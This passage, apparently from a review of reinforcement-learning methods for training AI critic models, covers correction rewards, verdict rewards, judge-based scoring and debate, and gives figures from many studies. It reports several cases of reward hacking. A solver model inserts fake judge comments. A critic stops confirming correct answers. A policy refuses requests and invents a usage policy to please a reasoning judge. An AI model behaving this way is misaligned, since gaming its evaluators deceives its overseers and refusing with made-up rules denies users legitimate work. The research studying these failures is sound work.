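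The correction reward replaces human judgements of critiques, but somebody still has to write good tests. If the tests miss a bug, the critic earns full reward for a revision that still contains it. Xie and colleagues started with 26,443 problems from programming sites and kept 18,820 after discarding malformed problems, faulty tests, duplicates and overlaps with their benchmarks.

Outside programming, known answers can serve the same purpose. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help a frozen model detect sarcasm in posts that combine a picture with text. It rewards feedback that leads to a verifiable correction and treats feedback that changes nothing as neutral. It checks answers against labels that mark each post as sarcastic or not, so it still needs labeled answers, though not labeled critiques.

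## Why is a successful correction not enough to train a good critic?

A correction reward doesn't measure whether the critic judged the original answer correctly. Xi and colleagues found that critics trained on correction rewards alone became either too cautious or too aggressive, and none got better at judging both right and wrong answers.

The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems from a set called GSM8K, with a critic and a frozen actor of 3 billion parameters each. It compared three rewards:

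| The actor's answer, before and after | Final-answer reward | Improvement reward | Repair-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the critic was trained with the final-answer reward or the improvement reward, the actor spoiled fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. These critics were too cautious and encouraged the actor to leave its answers alone. When the critic was trained with the repair-weighted reward, the actor repaired more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones.

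It makes sense that the final-answer and improvement rewards had the same effect, since they differ only by the original answer's score, which no critique can change.

During training, each critic's verdicts got better on right answers and worse on wrong ones, or the reverse. A critic can produce this pattern just by becoming more or less willing to object. For example, a critic might start out accepting 70% of right answers and rejecting 60% of wrong ones. If it became less willing to object, it might accept 85% of right answers but reject only 40% of wrong ones, without having learned anything about mathematics.

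### When does raising an alarm pay?

Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards target helpfulness and overlook discrimination. They don't explain why one reward led to caution and another to aggression, but a simple model, which is not from their paper, offers a reason. Suppose a critic can either approve an answer, which changes nothing, or raise an alarm, which makes the actor revise. Let

- *q* be the chance that the answer is wrong,
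- *h* be the chance that an alarm leads the actor to repair a wrong answer, and
- *b* be the chance that an alarm leads the actor to spoil a right answer.

Under the final-answer reward, approving earns 1 − q on average, and an alarm earns q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − b). The alarm pays when

q × h > (1 − q) × b.

Under the repair-weighted reward, a right answer that stays right is worth only 0.2, so spoiling one costs only 0.2. The alarm then pays when

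q × h > 0.2 × (1 − q) × b.

Take q = 0.2, h = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The left side is 0.04 under both rewards. The right side is 0.08 under the final-answer reward, so the critic does better to approve, but it is 0.016 under the repair-weighted reward, so the critic does better to raise the alarm.

In 1,000 answers like this, alarms would repair 40 and spoil 80. The actor would end up with 40 fewer right answers, so the total final-answer reward would fall from 800 to 760. Yet the total repair-weighted reward would rise from 160 to 184.

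The final-answer reward favors approving everything here, which is the best choice only for a critic that can't identify which 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The resulting critic is still too cautious, because one that could identify those answers would flag only them and gain 40 right answers. Approving is presumably easier to learn, and a critic that approves almost everything gets little further practice at describing errors.

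*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that reward sizes change how readily a critic objects. The models were trained with a verdict reward, which was normally 0.7 for any right verdict. When the reward was raised to 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and lowered to 0.6 for accepting a right one, the critic accepted fewer right answers, but a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. Swapping the two amounts had the opposite effect.

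### Verdicts first, corrections second

Critique-RL addresses this problem by training the critic's verdicts before its advice. After some imitation training, the critic goes through two stages of 500 steps each.

In stage one, a critique earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. A penalty discourages drift from the imitation-trained critic.

In stage two, the actor revises its answer and the reward becomes

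final-answer reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × drift from the stage-one critic.

The paper gives two values for β₁, 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix.

Adding a verdict reward of weight *w* changes the alarm condition to

q × (h + w) > (1 − q) × (b + w).

With the same *h* and *b* as before, raising an alarm increases the expected final-answer reward once the answer has a 33% chance of being wrong. Adding a verdict reward with a weight of 0.2 raises that threshold to 43%, so a critic with the same knowledge would be even more cautious about raising alarms. The benefit has to come from the critic getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which leaves fewer answers it is unsure about.

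Xi and colleagues compared their method with imitation and with the method from CTRL, which relies on the correction reward. These are the results with 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training | MATH: verdicts right | MATH: final accuracy | GSM8K: verdicts right | GSM8K: final accuracy | AQuA: verdicts right | AQuA: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – | 63.4% |
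| Imitation | 67.6% | 51.8% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 59.5% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 53.9% | 83.4% | 81.4% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| Critique-RL | 85.2% | 58.4% | 90.4% | 87.7% | 78.1% | 65.8% |

On MATH, the dataset MATH500 is drawn from, Critique-RL's verdicts were right 13.8 percentage points more often than CTRL's, and the actor's final accuracy was 4.5 points higher. On AQuA, Critique-RL's verdicts were right 6.4 points more often, but final accuracy was only 0.8 points higher, or two questions out of 254.

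A developer could also skip the separate critic and train the actor to correct itself. SCoRe, a method that does this, reached 56.5% on MATH. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher with the separate critic, although its actor received no reinforcement learning.

Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Training | MATH: verdicts right | MATH: final accuracy | AQuA: verdicts right | AQuA: final accuracy |
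|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |
| Stage one only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
| Stage two only | 79.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| No verdict reward or drift penalty in stage two | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |
| Improvement reward in stage two | 82.6% | 48.2% | 68.4% | 53.9% |
| Repair-weighted reward in stage two | 82.0% | 47.7% | 68.4% | 54.7% |

In the fourth row, stage two used the correction reward without the verdict reward or the drift penalty. The critic's verdicts became worse than they had been after stage one, by 1 point on MATH and 6.6 points on AQuA, because the correction reward had started to undo what the critic had learned.

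The evidence for the order of the stages is weaker. Stage two alone, which rewards verdicts and corrections together, came within a point of the full method's final accuracy on MATH, even though the full method had an extra stage of training. The AQuA results look noisy. The improvement reward should work as well as the final-answer reward on average, yet final accuracy was 2.8 points lower with it, so other gaps of that size may also be due to chance.

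Repeating both stages also helped. After a second round, the smaller critic's verdicts on MATH were right 86.5% of the time, and final accuracy was 51.0%.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* gives stronger support for the order. It trains one model to write web pages, criticise them and revise them, and it varies only the reward for the critiques. The scores below are for the revised pages on two benchmarks:

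| Reward for critiques | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts for 15 updates, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Rewarding both from the start was no better than rewarding verdicts alone. The verdict reward in this study also removes an easy way to score well. A page has several requirements, and the critic judges each one. The reward is

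share of unmet requirements judged correctly + share of met requirements judged correctly − 1.

A critic that approves everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that rejects everything also scores 0. A critic can score higher only by telling correct work from flawed work.

Tang and colleagues also started with verdicts and added corrections later. They give the critic a correction reward only if the original answer was wrong and the critic marked it wrong. If the critic marks a wrong answer correct and the actor fixes it anyway, the critic gets no reward.

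### When the actor would have repaired the answer anyway

A second problem is that a revision can succeed even when the critique is useless. This also made CTRL's reward noisy, and the rule above deals with part of it.

One test by Xi and colleagues suggests that answers can improve after revision even when the critic judges them poorly. The actor was a small reasoning model, and its first answers to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, were right 21.6% of the time. A critic trained with CTRL's method gave the right verdict on 21.3% of the answers, about what it would have scored by approving every one. Accuracy still rose to 29.0% after revision. The Critique-RL critic gave the right verdict on 51.1% of the answers, but accuracy after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.4%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from having a second attempt.

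The web-page study measured the effect of a second attempt directly, by training a version of the model that revises its pages without any critique:

| | WebRise: first page | WebRise: revised | WebGen-Bench: first page | WebGen-Bench: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Revision with critique | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Revising added 4.4 and 4.1 points without a critique, and 2.4 and 4.7 points with one. The version with critiques was better overall, but its first page already had much of that advantage. Critiques can matter more on other tasks. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), agents that shopped online or carried out simulated science tasks gained substantially more from a critic's feedback than from a fresh attempt without it.

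Once a critic is well trained, few of its critiques that lead to a successful repair seem to be useless. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 600 such critiques from Critique-RL, giving it the correct solutions for reference. GPT-4o judged that 96.2% of the critiques gave the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. These proportions are probably lower early in training, when the critic is weaker.

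The problem is worst when developers choose critiques for imitation by whether the revision succeeded. Suppose half of the critiques of wrong answers are sound and lead to a repair 60% of the time, while the other half are useless and are followed by a repair 20% of the time. If a developer keeps every critique whose single revision succeeded, a quarter of those kept will be useless (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If the actor instead attempts eight revisions per critique and the developer keeps critiques with at least four successes, the useless share falls to about 6%. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) adds a second check and keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

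GRPO is less affected by this problem, because the actor's own chance of repairing an answer benefits every critique of that answer equally. But if the actor can find its own mistakes when told to look again, "check your work" gets the same reward as a precise diagnosis, so the reward doesn't teach the critic to diagnose. GPT-3's word lists may be an example, since they improved about as much after "Improve the answer" as after a trained critic's feedback.

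Verdict rewards have a similar weakness, since a critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. The remedy of Yang and colleagues is to have the model revise the answer *n* times after reading the critique and count the *k* revisions that are correct. They then add a bonus to the 0.7 for a right verdict:

- 0.7 × k/n if the critique called the answer wrong, or
- 0.1 × k/n if it called the answer right.

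Suppose two critiques both reject a wrong answer. A reward for the verdict alone would give each of them 0.7. With a bonus for successful revisions, their rewards differ. The first critique identifies the error, and six of the eight revisions that follow it succeed, so it earns 0.7 + 0.525 = 1.225. The second objects to a correct step, and only two of eight revisions succeed, so it earns 0.7 + 0.175 = 0.875.

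Yang and colleagues used only one revision per critique in their experiments to save computing time. Even one revision improved both the model's answers and its verdicts on MATH500, but they did not test whether averaging several would help.

The bonus also leaves only a small penalty for false alarms, a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If the critic wrongly rejects a right answer and the model keeps it, the critic still receives a reward of 0.7, compared with 0.8 for approving it. With the earlier values of *h* and *b*, rejecting an answer would bring a higher expected reward than approving it once the answer had a 17% chance of being wrong.

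### A reward for each of the four outcomes

Another approach, used in *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is to give each of the four possible outcomes its own reward. *ReCrit* trains the model that receives the criticism and takes the critiques from fixed templates. Some templates challenge the answer, some ask for a check, and some express agreement, but none contains any information about the question, so the model has to work out for itself whether to change its answer.

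| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | +1.0 |
| Right answer kept | +0.6 |
| Wrong answer still wrong | −0.1 |
| Right answer spoiled | −1.0 |

Repairing an answer is worth 1.1 more than leaving it wrong, and keeping a right answer is worth 1.6 more than spoiling it. If a critic were trained on this reward, an alarm would pay when 1.1 × q × h > 1.6 × (1 − q) × b, which makes the reward more cautious than the final-answer reward. Here is how the rewards compare when h = 0.2 and b = 0.1:

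| Reward | Chance of a wrong answer above which an alarm pays (derived) |
|---|---|
| Repair-weighted | 9% |
| Verdict with revision bonus (Yang and colleagues) | 17% |
| Final-answer or improvement | 33% |
| Four outcomes (Xu and colleagues) | 42% |
| Final-answer plus 0.2 × verdict | 43% |
| Verdict, plus correction of rightly rejected answers (Tang and colleagues) | 45% |
| Verdict only | 50% |

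Only the 33% threshold maximises the actor's final accuracy in this model. The methods with higher thresholds lose a little accuracy on uncertain answers but provide a training signal that reduces the critic's uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.4% to 55.6% for one with 9 billion. They added the parts of the method to the larger model one at a time:

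| Training | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Final-answer reward | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Rewards based on the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Tuned reward sizes | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the reply to criticism | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| A second model picks the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

The final-answer reward increased repairs and spoiled answers almost equally, so it had almost no net benefit. Distinguishing the outcomes gave the largest single improvement. The last step, which isn't part of the reward, nearly tripled the share of spoiled answers but added even more repairs.

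The smaller model also spoiled more answers after training. Averaged over the three subjects, repairs rose from 0.3% to 19.1% of questions and spoiled answers from 1.4% to 5.5%. This may be partly because the method samples several first answers to a question and compares all the outcomes with each other. If two samples repair a wrong answer and two keep a right one, the average reward is 0.8, which is more than keeping a right answer earns, so training discourages the model from keeping right answers even though that was the correct choice.

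This kind of training could complement a critic, because an actor that ignores bad advice has a lower *b*, which lets the critic flag possible errors more often.

### Learning from test results without corrections

Two methods for code drop the correction reward entirely and train the critic to predict test results. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a critic and a coding model together. For each task, the coder writes eight programs and the tests run on all of them. The critic reads each program, writes a short diagnosis and estimates the chance that it passes. The critic then learns from three things:

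- whether the program passed,
- whether its scores for passing programs were at least 0.2 higher than those for failing ones, and
- what type of failure occurred, such as a timeout or a wrong function call.

The critic's score also influences the coder's training, but only as far as it agrees with the tests. The coder's advantage for each program is

advantage from the tests + 0.5 × ρ × advantage from the critic's score,

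where ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for those eight programs. If a program has an advantage of 1 from the tests and 0.8 from the critic, a reliable critic with ρ = 0.7 raises the total to 1.28. With ρ = 0.1, the total is only 1.04.

On six programming benchmarks, average accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for a coder trained on test results alone. Accuracy was 46.0% when the coder always trusted the critic's score and 45.2% when training ignored that score, so checking the critic's reliability helped. Part of the gain came from using the critic after training to choose which programs to test and to give feedback when they failed. With only one round of testing and feedback, accuracy was 46.9%. Removing the failure types from the critic's training lowered accuracy to 46.7%, so the diagnoses seem to have been useful even though the critic was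 not rewarded for successful repairs.

The critic can add only a limited amount to the coder's training. If all eight programs fail, the test results don't vary, so their correlation with the critic's scores, ρ, is undefined. GRPO also learns nothing from these groups, and they are where another source of reward would help most.

*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) uses the simplest verdict reward, +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The critic reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a problem, up to 64,000 tokens long, and writes an analysis before deciding whether the attempt succeeded. A correction reward would take a lot of compute here, because the agent would have to run again for each of the roughly 870,000 critiques used in training.

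The critic, with 30 billion parameters, first learned to imitate analyses by GPT-5.5, which had compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Reinforcement learning followed, on equal numbers of successes and failures. The test set had 43,445 attempts:

| | All verdicts right | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepting (derived) | 66% | 100% | 0% |
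| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

The untrained model identified only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. Imitation taught it to reject attempts, but its overall accuracy was no better than if it had accepted them all. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy by 18 points on successful attempts but by less than 2 on failed ones, so it still approved more than a third of the failures.

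Equal numbers of right and wrong answers matter when a critic is rewarded for correct verdicts, because it can otherwise get a lot of reward by favouring the more common verdict. Yang and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of their model's answers were right early in training. When they trained the model to criticise a random selection of these answers, its verdicts were right 74.9% of the time on a balanced test. When they used one right and one wrong answer per question, the figure was 78.6%.

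A balanced verdict reward still doesn't check the critic's reasons. Tang and colleagues found that critics trained by imitation often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning, and gave vague suggestions or restated the problem. Hu and Chong have so far evaluated only their critic's verdicts, not whether its written analyses correctly explain why an attempt failed.

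## How can a critic be rewarded when no test can check the correction?

Essays, advice and research plans have no unit tests or answer keys, and human raters need the most help with them. Even programming is only partly checkable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that tests don't show whether code is maintainable, and that people can't quickly judge an agent's work when a single attempt runs to millions of tokens.

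The usual substitute for a test is a judge, another language model that compares the revised answer with the original. The critic earns reward if the judge prefers the revision. This assumes that a model can compare two answers more reliably than it can compare two critiques.

### Scoring a critique by its revisions

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version of this RCO. It scores critiques as follows:

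1. An actor answers a question, and the critic writes four critiques of the answer.
2. The actor revises the answer five times in response to each critique.
3. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each revision with the original twice, swapping their order because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.
4. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The average of the ten scores is the critique's utility.

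If the revisions win seven comparisons, tie one and lose two, the utility is 0.75.

The critic writes all its critiques before training starts. Training then moves the probability of each one towards a target:

target = starting probability × exp(utility ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the average of exp(utility ÷ β) over the four critiques. This target is the best possible policy for a critic that earns the utility as its reward and pays a KL penalty of strength β. The training loss is the squared difference between the actual and the target change in log probability.

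Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the targets quite extreme. If the four utilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the best critique should become 3.6 times as likely as before, each of the middle two about a fifth as likely, and the worst about a hundredth as likely. If all four utilities are equal, the likelihoods should stay the same.

The training set had 8,000 answers by four Llama models, covering dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. That comes to 160,000 revisions and 320,000 judgements for each critic.

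For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same critics on the judge's direct preferences between critiques. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better output in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. This method had five times as many answers to learn from, so that both methods used a similar number of judgements. GPT-4 then compared revisions with originals on new questions. These are the shares of revisions it preferred when the critic was Llama-3-8B, with ties counting as half:

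| Task | Revision without a critique | Untrained critic | Trained on preferences between critiques | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.2% | 75.8% | 68.7% | 87.0% |
| Summarisation | 77.6% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Question answering | 79.9% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 69.8% | 63.8% | 76.2% |
| Code | 65.8% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 78.3% |
| All | 72.6% | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

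GPT-4 preferred nearly three quarters of the revisions even when the actor had no critique, so the untrained critic's 75.8% is only a small improvement. RCO beat the alternative by 5 to 11 points for all five critics in the study.

More convincing evidence comes from questions with known answers, which the judge was never given. On GSM8K, the actors' average accuracy was 42.1% before revision, 58.1% after revision with the untrained critic, 60.8% with the critic trained on preferences between critiques, and 71.0% with RCO. On MATH, the corresponding figures were 17.1%, 25.4%, 21.9% and 32.3%. So RCO's reward, which came from the judge, did lead to more correct answers. But the judge was probably much better at mathematics than most of these actors, and a developer training a leading model would not have a judge that much better than the model.

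### Why people preferred the critiques

Three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 answers and the revisions that a small Llama model made in response. They preferred RCO's critiques in 38% of cases and those of the critic trained on direct preferences in 29.5%, with the rest tied. They preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques in 47.5% of cases and those based on the other critic's in 27%. On code, the figures for revisions were 67.5% and 15%. The critique that readers prefer is therefore often not the one that leads to the better revision.

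The students also agreed with each other more often about revisions (74% to 80%) than about critiques (59% to 63%). This supports the assumption behind the method, at least for human judges.

When the students preferred RCO's critiques, their main reason was usually that the critiques were accurate, clear and constructive, with steps the actor could follow. The other critic's analysis was often more thorough, but its suggestions were vaguer. In one case it recommended citing academic studies, and the actor made some up.

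*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) also found that judges preferred one piece of feedback over another mainly for its actionable suggestions. Its method scores feedback without revising the story. Three reward models, trained on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback, score whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem, is specific to the story and would improve it. This takes much less work, but finding the biggest problem is arguably the most important part of a critic's job, and the reward models' scores for it correlated only moderately with people's (0.54, against 0.87 for specificity).

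### Did the actor follow the advice?

RCO rewards any critique that precedes a better revision, even if the actor ignored it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a critique based on how a particular actor uses it.

One approach began with an experiment in which an actor model, Qwen3-8B, revised its writing using critiques from either an 8-billion-parameter critic or a 32-billion-parameter one. A judge rated the larger critic's critiques slightly higher, but the actor followed them less closely. For a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the actor made most of these changes. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The actor adopted a few symbols and left the rival unconnected to the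 climax.

In their method, the judge (gpt-oss-120B) reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It gives each of these a score from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness,
- whether the revision follows the critique,
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique was about, and
- whether both stay faithful to the instruction.

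The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the only score used as the reward. No formula connects it to the other four scores, which are meant to make the judge consider each point first.

Training alternates between the two models for three rounds. In each round, the critic writes four critiques per answer and learns from their scores through GRPO while the actor stays fixed. The actor then revises its answers using the updated critic's advice. A judge that can't see the critiques selects revisions that are better than the originals, and the actor learns from 2,000 pairs of originals and better revisions through DPO. This is meant to teach the actor to write the better version on the first attempt and help the critic keep up with the actor's changing weaknesses.

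The actor's first answers scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark. The middle column shows how much one revision added before any actor training, and the last column shows the trained actor's score without a critic's help:

| Source of critiques | Gain from one revision | Actor's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | – |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | 75.41 |
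| Critic rewarded for the critique's quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore with alternating updates | – | 76.72 |

The gain fell to 0.55 when the actor received TAIScore critiques meant for other answers, so the content of the critiques mattered. On research reports, the share of key points covered rose from 71.9% to 75.2% with TAIScore and to 76.1% with alternating updates.

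The reward in the fourth row is close to RCO's but uses a single revision per critique, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. This puts it at a disadvantage. If the judge prefers 80% of revisions, all four critiques in a group get a reward of 1 about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the group then provides no learning signal for GRPO. TAIScore has ten levels, so ties are less frequent. Some of its advantage may come from this finer scale rather than from checking whether the actor followed the advice. Kim and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

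The differences between trained actors are small, but people noticed them. Three annotators compared answers to 50 writing prompts. The majority preferred the TAIScore actor on 35 prompts and the actor trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques on 7. Alternating updates beat a single stage of training 36 to 5.

### A critic that argues against the answer

In debate, the critic is meant to help the judge instead of the actor. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play two roles. "Alice" solves a competition mathematics problem, and "Bob" criticises the solution. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stays fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice earns *r*, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob earns 1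 − *r*.

The true answers served only to measure accuracy. In the baseline, where Alice faced the judge without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising even after accuracy peaked and fell. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward instead of getting better at the task. Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments.

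With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. That figure is rough because it depends on a single training run with true answers. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because without true answers a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

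Training did not make Bob an honest critic. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob soon almost never confirmed one, because it got more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice. Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and won nearly every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but could cut off explanations of subtle errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if Bob lies, because developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. That is reasonable for training an actor, but a successful debate doesn't necessarily produce a usable critic.

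In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether Bob could do better with true labels. They froze Alice and trained Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. So Bob could tell right solutions from wrong ones but struggled to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict may be too hard to change. The second task is also harder than ordinary debate, since Bob has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

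### Has the difficulty only moved?

One objection to all these methods is that the critic inherits the judge's errors and biases. If the judge can't detect a flaw, a critique that leads to its repair earns no extra reward. A judge that scores confident prose higher will also reward critiques that ask for more of it. The methods still depend on someone knowing what a good answer looks like.

Yu and colleagues have some evidence that the judge needn't be very good. They trained the Llama-3-8B critic with six different judges and measured each judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences:

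| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Revisions GPT-4 preferred after training |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5% |
| The critic itself | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| InternLM2-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6% |

A judge that was right 70% of the time worked almost as well as one that was right 90% of the time. Averaging helps explain this. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, more than half of ten judgements will be right 85% of the time. But averaging removes only random mistakes, so it won't help if the judge always misses a certain flaw. GPT-4 also did the final scoring, so any flaws that both it and the judges miss wouldn't show up in the last column.

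Longer training against a judge has produced worse results. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered grade-school mathematics problems with little written reasoning, judged its own answers, and was trained on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) found much the same pattern with a separate judge. Across 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, no policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 points, and with the weakest judges it fell steeply.

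A better judge helps, but only up to a point. Wang found that larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers than smaller ones from the same family, but the best judge in the study still accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that reason before giving a score. A small Llama model trained against one of them learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy against it, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred these refusals to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time. This is a problem for Brown-Cohen and Kenton's suggestion to use a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth on tasks without known answers. It also makes the human comparisons by Kim and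 colleagues more valuable than their benchmark scores.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree before accepting an answer, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. But having the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method depends on checking whether two final answers match, so it doesn't work for essays.

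Debate doesn't require a single right answer, but it needs a judge that can follow the argument. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat having one model argue its case only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues partly made up for a weaker judge by letting Alice reply to Bob. They also tested a simpler method, in which the judge compares two solutions and rewards the better one, but Alice learned to exploit it even faster than she learned to exploit the baseline. This is worrying for RCO, which relies on the same kind of comparison.

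There are reasons to expect less hacking from a critic, though. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy tries it and the judge rewards it, and exploits can be very rare at first. In that study, only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained any of 14 known kinds of exploit. RCO's critic can influence the judge only through the revisions of an actor that isn't learning to fool the judge. The critic also learns from a fixed set of critiques, so it can't keep searching for new weaknesses. The alternating method of Kim and colleagues has neither protection, since both models keep learning from gpt-oss-120B's judgements. Kim and colleagues checked those judgements against Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both judges had a preference. But the critiques and revisions in that check came from untrained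 models, which hadn't yet had a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

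## Does a trained critic still work when the model it criticises changes?

A critic trained on one actor's errors may later face different errors, either because the actor improves during training or because a developer pairs the critic with another, possibly stronger, actor. Trained critics have helped in both situations. But in the clearest cases of a small critic helping a stronger actor, the critic had first learned from an answer check or from a stronger model.

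### When the actor improves

Suppose an actor fails 100 tasks, 80 through basic mistakes and 20 through subtle ones. A critic correctly diagnoses 90% of the basic mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, which makes 72 + 4 = 76 of the 100 failures. Training then removes 75 of the basic mistakes. Of the 25 failures that remain, the critic diagnoses 4.5 + 4 = 8.5, or 34%. The critic hasn't got worse, but most of the errors it learned to recognise have disappeared, and it has had little practice with the rest. (OpenAI replaced the opposing critic twice for a similar reason while contractors were planting bugs.)

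*No More Stale Feedback* calls this problem critic staleness. Its method, ECHO, trains the critic and the actor together on tasks in four simulated environments: online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that need several searches (DeepSearch). Both models start from the same small language model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The actor attempts a task, and the environment gives the attempt a score *s* between 0 and 1.
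2. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques.
3. The actor tries again eight times, each time with a different critique in view, and the environment scores each new attempt.
4. GRPO updates both models. The actor's reward is the new score, *s′*, and the critic's reward is

ln( (1.1 − s) ÷ (1.1 − s′) ).

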